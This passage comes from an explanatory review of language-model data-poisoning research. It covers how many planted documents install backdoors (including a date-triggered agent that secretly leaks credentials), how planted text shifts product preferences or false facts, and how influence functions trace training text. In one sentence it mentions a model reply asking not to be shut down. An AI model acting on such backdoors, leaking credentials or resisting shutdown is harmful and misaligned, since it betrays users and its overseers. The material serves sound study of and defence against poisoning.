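A likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor, as in the worked example of 250 documents against 10,000, so doubling the clean text adds nothing that directly opposes the planted behaviour. This explanation predicts the results of the runs on half and twice the usual text, but Souly and colleagues did not test it. They would have had to add documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger and see whether more poisoned documents were needed.

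Another possible reason is that larger models are more sample-efficient. They learn more from each example, which could make up for the additional clean text. Some experiments suggest that size helps. Besides the fine-tuning studies, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rose with model size when every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. But in the runs where model size stayed fixed, extra clean text did little to dilute the poison's effect, so there was little to make up for. Sample efficiency may therefore explain why the larger models picked up the gibberish backdoor slightly sooner, while contributing less to the near-constant count.

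Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. They compared Pythia batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, and found that the model needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser. A gradient step averages over its whole batch, so 500 poisoned examples move the weights only once if they share a batch, but 500 times if they are spread over 500 batches, with each step building on the previous ones. This may partly explain why the language switch took about 4,100 examples to work well when the batches were wholly poisoned, at 1,024 examples each, while 250 scattered documents were enough for gibberish.

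The density results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers leave a proper test to future work. They saw the effect only when a batch contained many poisoned examples, which is unlikely when an outsider's documents are scattered through a huge corpus. In that case, nearly every poisoned document falls in a different batch, so the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of gradient steps that include one.

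The hypothesis matters for someone who can get only a few pages into the corpus. Anthropic argues that the exact number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But if the number of separate gradient steps matters, one very long page might have less effect than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. The main experiment can't settle this, because its poisoned documents had the same average length in every run.

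### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues planted simple, low-stakes behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

A later paper, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but puts the number needed much higher. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to act as a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent was supposed to do the user's task correctly but also issue an extra command that leaked the user's credentials, without mentioning it. The researchers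 assumed that the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so can choose all the data. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

The backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level. Even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned data rose. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the clean data varied only fourfold here, versus a hundredfold in their fine-tuning tests on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo.

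Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in the random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while the final training losses were almost identical. An attacker who gets only one chance, as an outsider does with each new model, would have to plant well over the minimum number of documents to be reasonably sure of success.

The clean examples still mattered because they taught the model when to leave out the extra command. Among the models with the backdoor installed, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean as poisoned examples issued the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An outsider's documents will always be a tiny minority of pretraining data, so having too few clean examples is mainly a problem for someone poisoning a small fine-tuning dataset.

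The threshold of 750 or more is about ten times the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch languages. Different models, training settings and definitions of success may explain some of the gap, but producing a hidden command alongside a correct one is also harder to learn than switching languages. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents in pretraining, and after ordinary post-training their agent ran a malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of documents needed for one very simple backdoor, measured straight after pretraining.

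### When a larger corpus dilutes the text

Some effects of planted text do seem to depend on its share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ignored backdoors and measured how much poisoned text harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. They defined the damage Δ as the perplexity of the poisoned model divided by that of a matching clean model, minus one. A power law described their results well:

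Δ ≈ C × ε<sup>a</sup>,

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data.

They then proved that if the training loss varies smoothly with ε, and the clean model is at a bowl-shaped minimum of its loss, a should generally equal 2. Doubling a small poisoning rate would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare but influential training examples for which the smooth approximation fails. Both C and a rose with model size and changed during training. Halder and colleagues fitted the law to models at about the same point in training, where the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned tokens rise together. Their results therefore describe how damage grows with the rate, but don't show that the rate matters more than the count.

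Research on memorisation poses a more direct challenge. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions at controlled frequencies. How well the models memorised a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus. When a password appeared only once, a model trained on a smaller corpus memorised it better. Further runs, with texts inserted at different phases of training, showed that models could forget texts that stopped appearing.

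This result casts doubt on the explanation based on uncontested triggers. No other document contradicts a random password either, yet a larger corpus still made it harder to memorise. The findings may differ because all 250 poisoned documents repeat one simple rule, while a password or passage has to be stored exactly, often from very few copies. The spacing of the documents may also matter. In the 13-billion-weight runs, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. If 250 were spread over 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the corpus used for Olmo 3, one would appear about every 24 billion. If models forget between exposures, the number of documents needed would eventually rise as the corpus grows, but the backdoor experiments have not been large enough to show at what size.

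A claim about which kettle is safest is more like the biographies in *Hubble* than like a trigger that makes a model output gibberish, because the model has to store a specific fact about a product. Even if nobody contradicted the claim, its author would probably need more copies of it as the corpus grew.

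## When the planted answer has to compete with correct text

A claim that one kettle is the safest has to compete with every review and forum post that recommends another. A backdoor avoids this competition because its trigger appears on no ordinary page. If frequency alone determined the model's answer, 250 planted documents against 10,000 others would give the planted answer a probability of about 2%. Several groups have measured what happens in practice, and they often call the outcome a "belief", which here means only that a model tends to give one answer rather than another.

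### Four attacks with the same budget

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who traced pages of false text served to crawlers.) The researchers pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. They scattered the poisoned documents, which imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, at random through the corpus. They then post-trained the models to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and compared them with unpoisoned models that had gone through the same stages.

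| Attack | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Context extraction | Repeats the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Answers harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
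| Belief manipulation | Favours one product or one false answer | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

With the trigger present, the jailbreak often made the models produce incoherent text instead of the intended harmful instructions. The models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so safety training did not cause this failure. The researchers suggest that their models, which were trained on about 5% of the full dataset, were not capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour.

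Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate that works by reducing it in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%, but only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear after post-training at 0.001%, which is one million tokens. This is consistent with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, where 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and 168,000 were not. Zhang and colleagues tested contested answers only at 0.1%, so the 0.001% threshold may not hold for them.

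### How far the planted preferences moved

For the belief attack, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things to compare on a matter of fact. They chose at random which product to favour, for example HP printers over Epson. For the factual pairs, they always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, with one answer favouring each side. The researchers used 40 of these questions in the poisoned text and kept the other 10 for testing.

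The test compared the probabilities of two complete answers, one favouring the planted side and the other opposing it. The attack succeeded on a question if the planted answer was more probable. Poisoned models assigned it the higher probability more often than clean ones did, for both products and facts, and the difference persisted through both stages of post-training. No increase exceeded 25 percentage points, the top of the chart's scale. In one sample, the largest model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

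This effect is much weaker than near-universal gibberish. If the researchers divided the 100 million tokens evenly among the 100 comparisons, each comparison got about a million, which was enough for the gibberish attack. At perhaps 50 tokens per conversation, that is about 20,000 conversations per comparison, with each of the 40 training questions repeated about 500 times. Competition probably explains only part of the difference, because gibberish is also easier to learn than a statement about a particular printer. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to plant the same kind of statement about both real and invented products.

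The scoring also makes it hard to tell from the result what users would see. A planted answer that moves from slightly less to slightly more probable than its rival counts as a full success, while one that moves from very improbable to nearly level doesn't count at all. The models were also weak for their family. The largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version, so the models may have learned the correct answers less firmly than a commercial model would.

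Smaller budgets seem to have less lasting effects. When Graf and colleagues planted similar claims about companies at a budget of 0.001%, fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted lasted better, and their larger budget is a plausible reason, though the two groups also used different models and post-training data.

### Medical misinformation and the meaning of 0.001%

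A poisoning rate can look tiny because it is a share of all the training text, not just the text on the poisoned subject. In a well-known study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025), replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001% of the total, with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, or about 500 tokens each.

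Misinformation must have made up a much larger share of the text on its own topic. TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 60 medical topics, and that documents mentioning them made up about 4.5% of The Pile, the public corpus they used. An average topic would then account for 0.075% of the documents. If those documents are of ordinary length, that is about 75 million of 100 billion tokens, and one million tokens of misinformation would be about 1.3% of the text on the topic. The figure would be lower for vaccines if they get more coverage than the average topic, as they may well do. But many documents mention a topic only in passing and don't contradict the misinformation, and leaving them out would raise the figure.

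The 2,000 articles had a measurable effect on a subject that many other documents discuss. But a 4.8% rise is small, whether relative or in percentage points, and it covers harmful content in general, so it doesn't show that any particular false answer became more probable than the correct one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer could easily miss the effect. The researchers therefore built a separate check that compares a model's output with a database of biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

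Futurism reports that the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. An outsider would find it harder to get the articles into a training corpus than to produce them, and the team skipped that step.

### Overwriting facts that nearly every source agrees on

Developers sometimes update a finished model by training it further on newer text, which is called continual pretraining. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used it to attack facts that hardly any source disputes, such as the capital of France and the fastest land animal. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one (Marseille and the tiger), then produced text asserting one or the other in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, academic papers, forums and social media. The main experiments covered 52 facts and four sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 500 million to 7 billion weights.

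| Share of poisoned examples | How often models gave the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% to 28% |
| 50% | More than 60% in most models |
| 90% or 100% | 79% to 91% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. The 3-billion-weight model gave the wrong answer least often at every ratio of false to correct text, while the largest model gave it most often when nearly all the text was false. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-weight model, so the models were switching to the planted answer rather than answering less clearly.

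Churina and colleagues conclude that even minimal exposure can shift well-established facts, but the lowest share they tested was 10%. That is 10,000 times the rate at which the gibberish attack still worked in pretraining. The ratios they list also don't include zero, so some of the wrong answers at 10% could be mistakes the models would also have made after clean training.

The number of false examples may have been quite small, though. At least one run lasted 11,610 steps of four examples each, or about 46,000 examples. If the 10% runs were as long, each fact had about 90 false examples. This may be a case of a few documents beating a well-covered fact, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Each false example was one of four in its gradient step, compared with one of 1,024 in the Pythia experiments of Souly and colleagues. The false text also came after all the original pretraining,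 in a corpus devoted to a few dozen facts.

Whether a planted answer appears also depends on how someone asks. When the models had to name the rubber object that hockey players hit by completing a sentence or filling in a structured form, they began to answer wrongly, with "a ball", once 10% of the training text was false. The wrong answer appeared at 90% for a multiple-choice question and only at 100% for a direct question. An author who tests only one wording could easily mistake a narrow effect for a broad one.

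The researchers measured the strength of each preference by

ΔLL = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

which is positive if the correct answer is the more probable and negative if the wrong one is. A ΔLL of 0.7 means that the correct answer is about twice as probable. They then made a similar comparison, using only the first token of each answer, at every layer of the network, which shows roughly where in the calculation the preference changes. In a question about zebras, the healthy and poisoned versions both favoured the correct answer in the early layers, and the poisoned version switched to okapi at the ninth. For the fastest animal, the correct answer kept its lead until the last few layers. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the poisoned text had not erased the original fact. It had added something later in the calculation that overrode it.

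### Plausibility and what else the model has learned

Some false claims are far easier to plant than others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic-document fine-tuning, a method safety researchers use to give a model a chosen false fact. A language model writes documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that take the fact for granted. The researchers then train a finished model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In the main experiments, they trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long.

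The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training, the model used the higher temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven, a task quite unlike the documents it had trained on. For most facts, it kept to the planted answer even after a prompt warned that its recent training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests on Qwen3-32B. One of its answers mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

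Models given a false fact only in the prompt often used it but abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to fix this by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. That worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned false facts more often than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

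The most far-fetched claims did not hold up as well, even with training. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A likely reason is that the false law conflicts not only with pages that state the correct one, but also with text about orbits, tides and satellites that never mentions the formula. A false oven temperature conflicts with less other text, and a false report that a golfer turned down a move to a rival league conflicts with hardly any.

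Before any training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability predicted fairly well which facts would take hold, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's own plausibility ratings for each fact were much less predictive. The first result makes sense if training raises the planted answer's score from wherever it starts, since an answer that starts far behind needs a larger increase to overtake the correct one.

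They also looked for differences between planted and genuine facts in the model's internal activity. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model treats it as false, because synthetic documents have quirks, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

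### Variety and consistency

Repeating a claim many times and stating it in many ways have different effects. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. With fewer prompts, the model answered direct questions about the false fact almost as before, but applied it much less often to questions that only touched on it. For plausible facts, a smaller set of documents repeated over several passes also worked well. But for one far-fetched fact, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training reduced the planted answer's frequency on open questions from 80% to 50%.

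The printer comparisons fit this pattern. Forty questions, repeated many times, were enough to influence the answers to ten new questions about the same pair. But the new ones were still direct questions about which of the two was better, so they don't show whether the preference would carry over to a request such as one for a list of equipment for a small office.

Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the planted story in places, expressed it vaguely, and showed obvious signs of machine writing. Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly helped considerably, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less. The benefit of removing contradictions agrees with Krestnikov's finding that errors compete better with correct text when they all follow one rule.

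Correct text can be inconsistent too, especially about products. Suppose 10,000 pages recommend a safest kettle, split evenly among 50 brands, so that each has 200. An author who adds 250 pages for another brand has only 2.4% of the total, but more than any rival. A program that always picks the most probable answer would then name the author's brand every time. Real markets are less evenly divided, and the leading brands would probably have thousands of pages. Still, with the same amount of coverage, a question with many defensible answers may be easier to win than one where every other source agrees. Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs, so their results don't cover this case.

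### Whether the source matters

A model might learn more from some kinds of source than others, even though nobody labels which documents are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated this as a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). If claims in one kind of document often help a model predict other text, and claims in another kind don't, training could make later documents of the first kind more influential. Slocum and colleagues say this work suggests that models may come to favour documents that look trustworthy.

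They found little sign of it in their own tests. They rewrote the synthetic documents to feature real, well-known people and institutions, fictional but believable ones, or none. Training implanted the facts about equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the planted facts on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

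The two findings may not conflict. In the fine-tuning experiments, all the documents about a fact agreed, so the model never had to predict text from reliable and unreliable sources that disagreed. Pretraining on the web involves many such disagreements. *Formality is Favored*, which trained a model on contradictory texts, found that it favoured the more formal ones. Someone planting a claim can easily imitate a formal style, but would find it harder to influence a model that had learned to give more weight to particular publishers. A model could give them more weight only if the publisher's name, or some other clue to it, remained in the text after extraction.

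### Order of exposure

Training order probably also matters when planted and correct text compete, because each gradient step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Correct text that keeps appearing after the planted text lowers the planted answer's score again. Souly and colleagues found that even a backdoor with no competing text faded during further training on clean text, and correct text about the same question should weaken a planted answer more directly.

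In the studies that most clearly overturned existing answers, the false text came last in training. Slocum et al. and Churina et al. both started from finished models and stopped training soon after planting the claims. Zhang et al. mixed their claims through pretraining and got weaker effects. The experiments also used different models, amounts of text and tests, so they can't show how much of the difference in effect comes from the order. Planting the same claim at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical pretraining runs would isolate the effect of order.

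An outsider has little control over whether a model trains on a planted page before or after the text that contradicts it. A developer that trains a new model from scratch will usually shuffle the page in with older ones. If the developer instead updates an existing model with recent pages, the model trains on a newly published claim after most of the text that contradicts it. The developer also chooses what correct text to include in the update.

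### Well-covered and rarely discussed questions

None of these experiments shows that a small, fixed number of documents can make a model prefer a planted answer when much other text gives the correct one. To show this, researchers would have to keep the number of planted documents the same while increasing the amount of correct text, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested their contested answers at one poisoning rate and one corpus size. Alber and colleagues found a measurable change in harmful content, but did not show that the model came to prefer a particular answer. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false text, but never below 10%.

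Slocum and colleagues tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. The false facts usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and adding more continued to strengthen the least plausible ones. But the researchers always mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, so half the training text supported a single claim. In pretraining, the same documents would be a tiny fraction of the corpus, and the model would keep seeing new text that contradicted them. A few thousand documents is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the number needed for a well-covered question.

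According to TechSpot, The Pile contains over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics, an average of more than 230,000 per topic. Most of these references won't address any one question, but even if only one in twenty did, an author would need more than 11,000 documents to match the competing references in number.

The same arithmetic looks much better for an author whose question few people have written about. If frequency alone decided the matter, 250 planted documents would get these shares of the probability:

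| Documents with the correct answer | Share for the planted answer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 25 | 91% |
| None | 100% |

The fine-tuning results also support this, since the easiest facts to plant were recent events that the model's earlier training text did not contradict. Churina and colleagues report results that seem to conflict with it. In their experiments, common facts such as the fastest animal changed readily, while answers to questions they describe as specialised or tied to a date were more stable. But they did not measure how often each fact occurs in the original training text, and one of their stable examples, the word for a doctor who performs operations, is widely known. The wrong answers also varied in plausibility, which could matter more than how often the correct answer appears in the training text. A tiger, for example, is a believable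 answer for the fastest animal.

A planted claim has little competition when few other pages cover the subject, but the model still has to learn it. The *Hubble* experiments showed that even uncontested text is harder to memorise in a larger corpus. Twenty-five pages about an obscure safety valve could outnumber all the other pages on the subject and still have little effect on the model. A few hundred or a few thousand might be enough, but the experiments so far don't establish how many pages a claim of this kind needs in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Questions about new products, small companies and little-known people are probably the most vulnerable, because an author may be able to publish more text about them than everyone else combined.

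## Measuring how much one document changes a model

The most direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare the answers. Comparing a hundred drafts of a page this way would take a hundred extra training runs. An influence function estimates a document's effect using only one trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Developers can also use it to trace a behaviour back to particular texts.

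### Deriving the influence function

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a corpus of N documents. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z when the weights have the values θ. Training looks for the weights θ<sub>0</sub> that minimise the average loss,

J(θ) = [L(z<sub>1</sub>, θ) + … + L(z<sub>N</sub>, θ)] / N.

If we add a new document z with weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The corpus is unchanged when ε is 0, and the new document counts as much as each of the others when ε is 1/N. The influence function measures how fast the best model weights change as ε increases from 0.

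At a minimum, the loss is level in every direction. The best weights therefore satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ<sub>0</sub>) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ<sub>0</sub>).

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J, which describe how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. The gradient gives the direction in which the new document pushes the weights, and the inverse Hessian H<sup>−1</sup> converts that push into a shift of the minimum. The same push moves the minimum much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply.

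The last step turns the shift in weights into a change in behaviour. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of the author's answer minus that of its main rival. Multiplying the shift in each weight by the slope of f for that weight, and adding up the results, gives

change in f ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f(θ<sub>0</sub>) · H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ<sub>0</sub>).

A positive result predicts that adding the document will favour the author's answer. Some papers reverse the sign because they estimate the effect of removing a document.

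### Two small examples

The formula is almost exact for an ordinary average. Take 1,000 numbers that average 0, and a model with a single weight θ that estimates the average by minimising the loss ½(x − θ)². The best θ is 0. Now add a number at 5. The gradient of its loss at θ = 0 is −5, and the Hessian is 1, so the predicted shift is

−(1/1,000) × 1 × (−5) = 0.005.

The true new average is 5/1,001, or about 0.004995. The estimate is 0.1% too high because the formula ignores the small amount of curvature that the new point adds. The error grows with the size of the change. For 250 extra points at 5, the formula predicts a shift of 1.25, but the true shift is 1,250/1,250, or 1.

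The same method works for the earlier corpus, in which 10,000 documents answer a question with A and 250 answer it with B. It predicts that one more document with B will raise B's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's, by 1/250, or 0.004. The exact rise is ln(251/250), about 0.003992. If only one document had given B, the method would predict a rise of 1 from adding a second, but the exact rise would be ln 2, about 0.69. One document therefore has its largest proportional effect on an answer that hardly any other document gives, and the method is least accurate there.

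### Why neural networks break the assumptions

Unlike the average, a language model has many weights, its loss is not bowl-shaped, and it has no single minimum that training reaches exactly. Grosse and colleagues point out that many settings of the weights may fit a corpus equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. They also note that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and the formula can then predict, absurdly, that training on a document would raise the loss on that document.

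Flat directions also make the predicted shift less reliable. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that most of the curvatures in a typical network are close to zero. Dividing the gradient by a curvature of 0.0001 multiplies it by 10,000, so a small error in the gradient becomes a very large error in the predicted shift.

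Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions of this kind and found ways to deal with four. They proved, for instance, that the loss doesn't have to be bowl-shaped everywhere for the altered corpus to have a solution near the original one, although retraining isn't guaranteed to reach it. They could not deal with the fifth assumption, that a small change in the corpus produces a proportionally small change in the final weights. Gradient steps build on one another, so two training runs that differ only slightly at first can drift further apart. The predictions therefore become less accurate as training goes on, even if both runs use the same batches in the same order.

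They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, not of retraining from scratch. This seriously limits the method's usefulness to an author whose page enters a pretraining corpus, because thousands of gradient steps may follow the one that includes the page.

### Approximations for large models

Even if the assumptions held, nobody could compute the formula exactly for a large model. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so 7 billion weights give 49 billion billion entries.

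Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, G + λI. G includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, but treats those outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. This rules out negative curvature. λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies the push in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 by about 10 instead of 10,000.

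Damping also makes the formula estimate weights that would lower the loss on the new document while staying close to the current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against this quantity, but left open how well it matches the effect of real training.

G is still far too large to invert directly, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 16 million each. EK-FAC then corrects this curvature using the measured size of the gradients along each of its main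 directions. K-FAC is the same method without this correction. A program needs to apply the inverse curvature only once per question, and then scoring each document takes one gradient and one dot product.

Other methods simplify further. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). TrackStar compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also scales the gradients to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking. It then scores each document by how closely its gradient's direction matches that of the question. The simplest approach, often called gradient similarity, leaves out the curvature.

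### Early findings in pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models anyone had applied them to before were image models with 300 million. A few training sequences had much more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many, which suggests that the models' typical behaviours don't come from memorising a handful of texts. If so, someone who can publish only a few texts is less likely to change those behaviours.

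The kind of text that most influenced a model's output changed with model size. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequences included a science fiction passage about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Rankings from a small proxy model may therefore favour text that shares words with the query, even when text that shares its ideas would have more influence on a larger target.

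Influence also depended on word order. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. By this measure, a page that names a brand before mentioning kettle safety would do little to make a model name that brand when asked about kettle safety.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chang and colleagues found TrackStar worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a given fact. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. TrackStar may still have been right about which passages influenced the model, because the passage that states a fact most clearly is not necessarily the one the model learned it from. To find out, researchers have to remove text and train the model again.

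### Tests on controlled data

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model on the remaining text, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each question came from the removed text.

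The share varied widely by subject. With the best method, it reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% on a mixed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC worked best for grammar, TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments with no verb, such as a place name followed by a date, which the researchers attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. A high-scoring page about kettles might similarly mention the brand but make no claim about its safety. Such pages may still affect the model's answers, since a model could learn to produce a name more readily without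 learning a reason for it. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models must have got many facts right with the help of other text.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, report a clearer success. They trained models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without those 60,000. For every pattern, and for all five models they had started from, this reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less,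 so the EK-FAC scores reflected more than shared vocabulary.

These results show that influence scores can identify groups of training text that matter. The evidence is weaker for single documents, and both sets of experiments used models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Tests on fine-tuning data

The evidence from fine-tuning is less favourable to influence methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. Given a harmful reply from the fine-tuned model, an influence method should rank a harmful training example first. When half the examples were harmful, the methods usually did. When only 20 in 250 were harmful, three influence methods succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time on the Meta model, no better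 than the 8% expected from choosing at random. On the Mistral model, they succeeded 10% to 21% of the time. A simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the network, succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models.

The methods also usually ranked an example with the right backdoor trigger first when the data contained only one trigger, but their success rate fell to between 16% and 43% when it contained five different triggers. This would limit their value to a developer trying to trace poisoned text.

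Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential example would be of the same kind as the reply, which favours a method that looks for similar text. They tested this assumption by retraining in only one of the three tasks, where the examples chosen by similar activity produced better models on two of three datasets. They didn't test EK-FAC, but they identified a plausible weakness in the methods they did test. In a very large network, damping can make the inverse Hessian nearly the same in every direction, so the full formula ranks examples much as plain gradient similarity does.

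They also object, more broadly, that one can tell little about a change in behaviour from a change in weights. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the Meta model's weights by about the same distance, yet the harmful data raised the share of dangerous requests it answered by about 91 percentage points, and the harmless data by less than one. This is a good reason not to rely on distance alone, but it doesn't refute the influence function, whose last step accounts for the direction in which the weights move.

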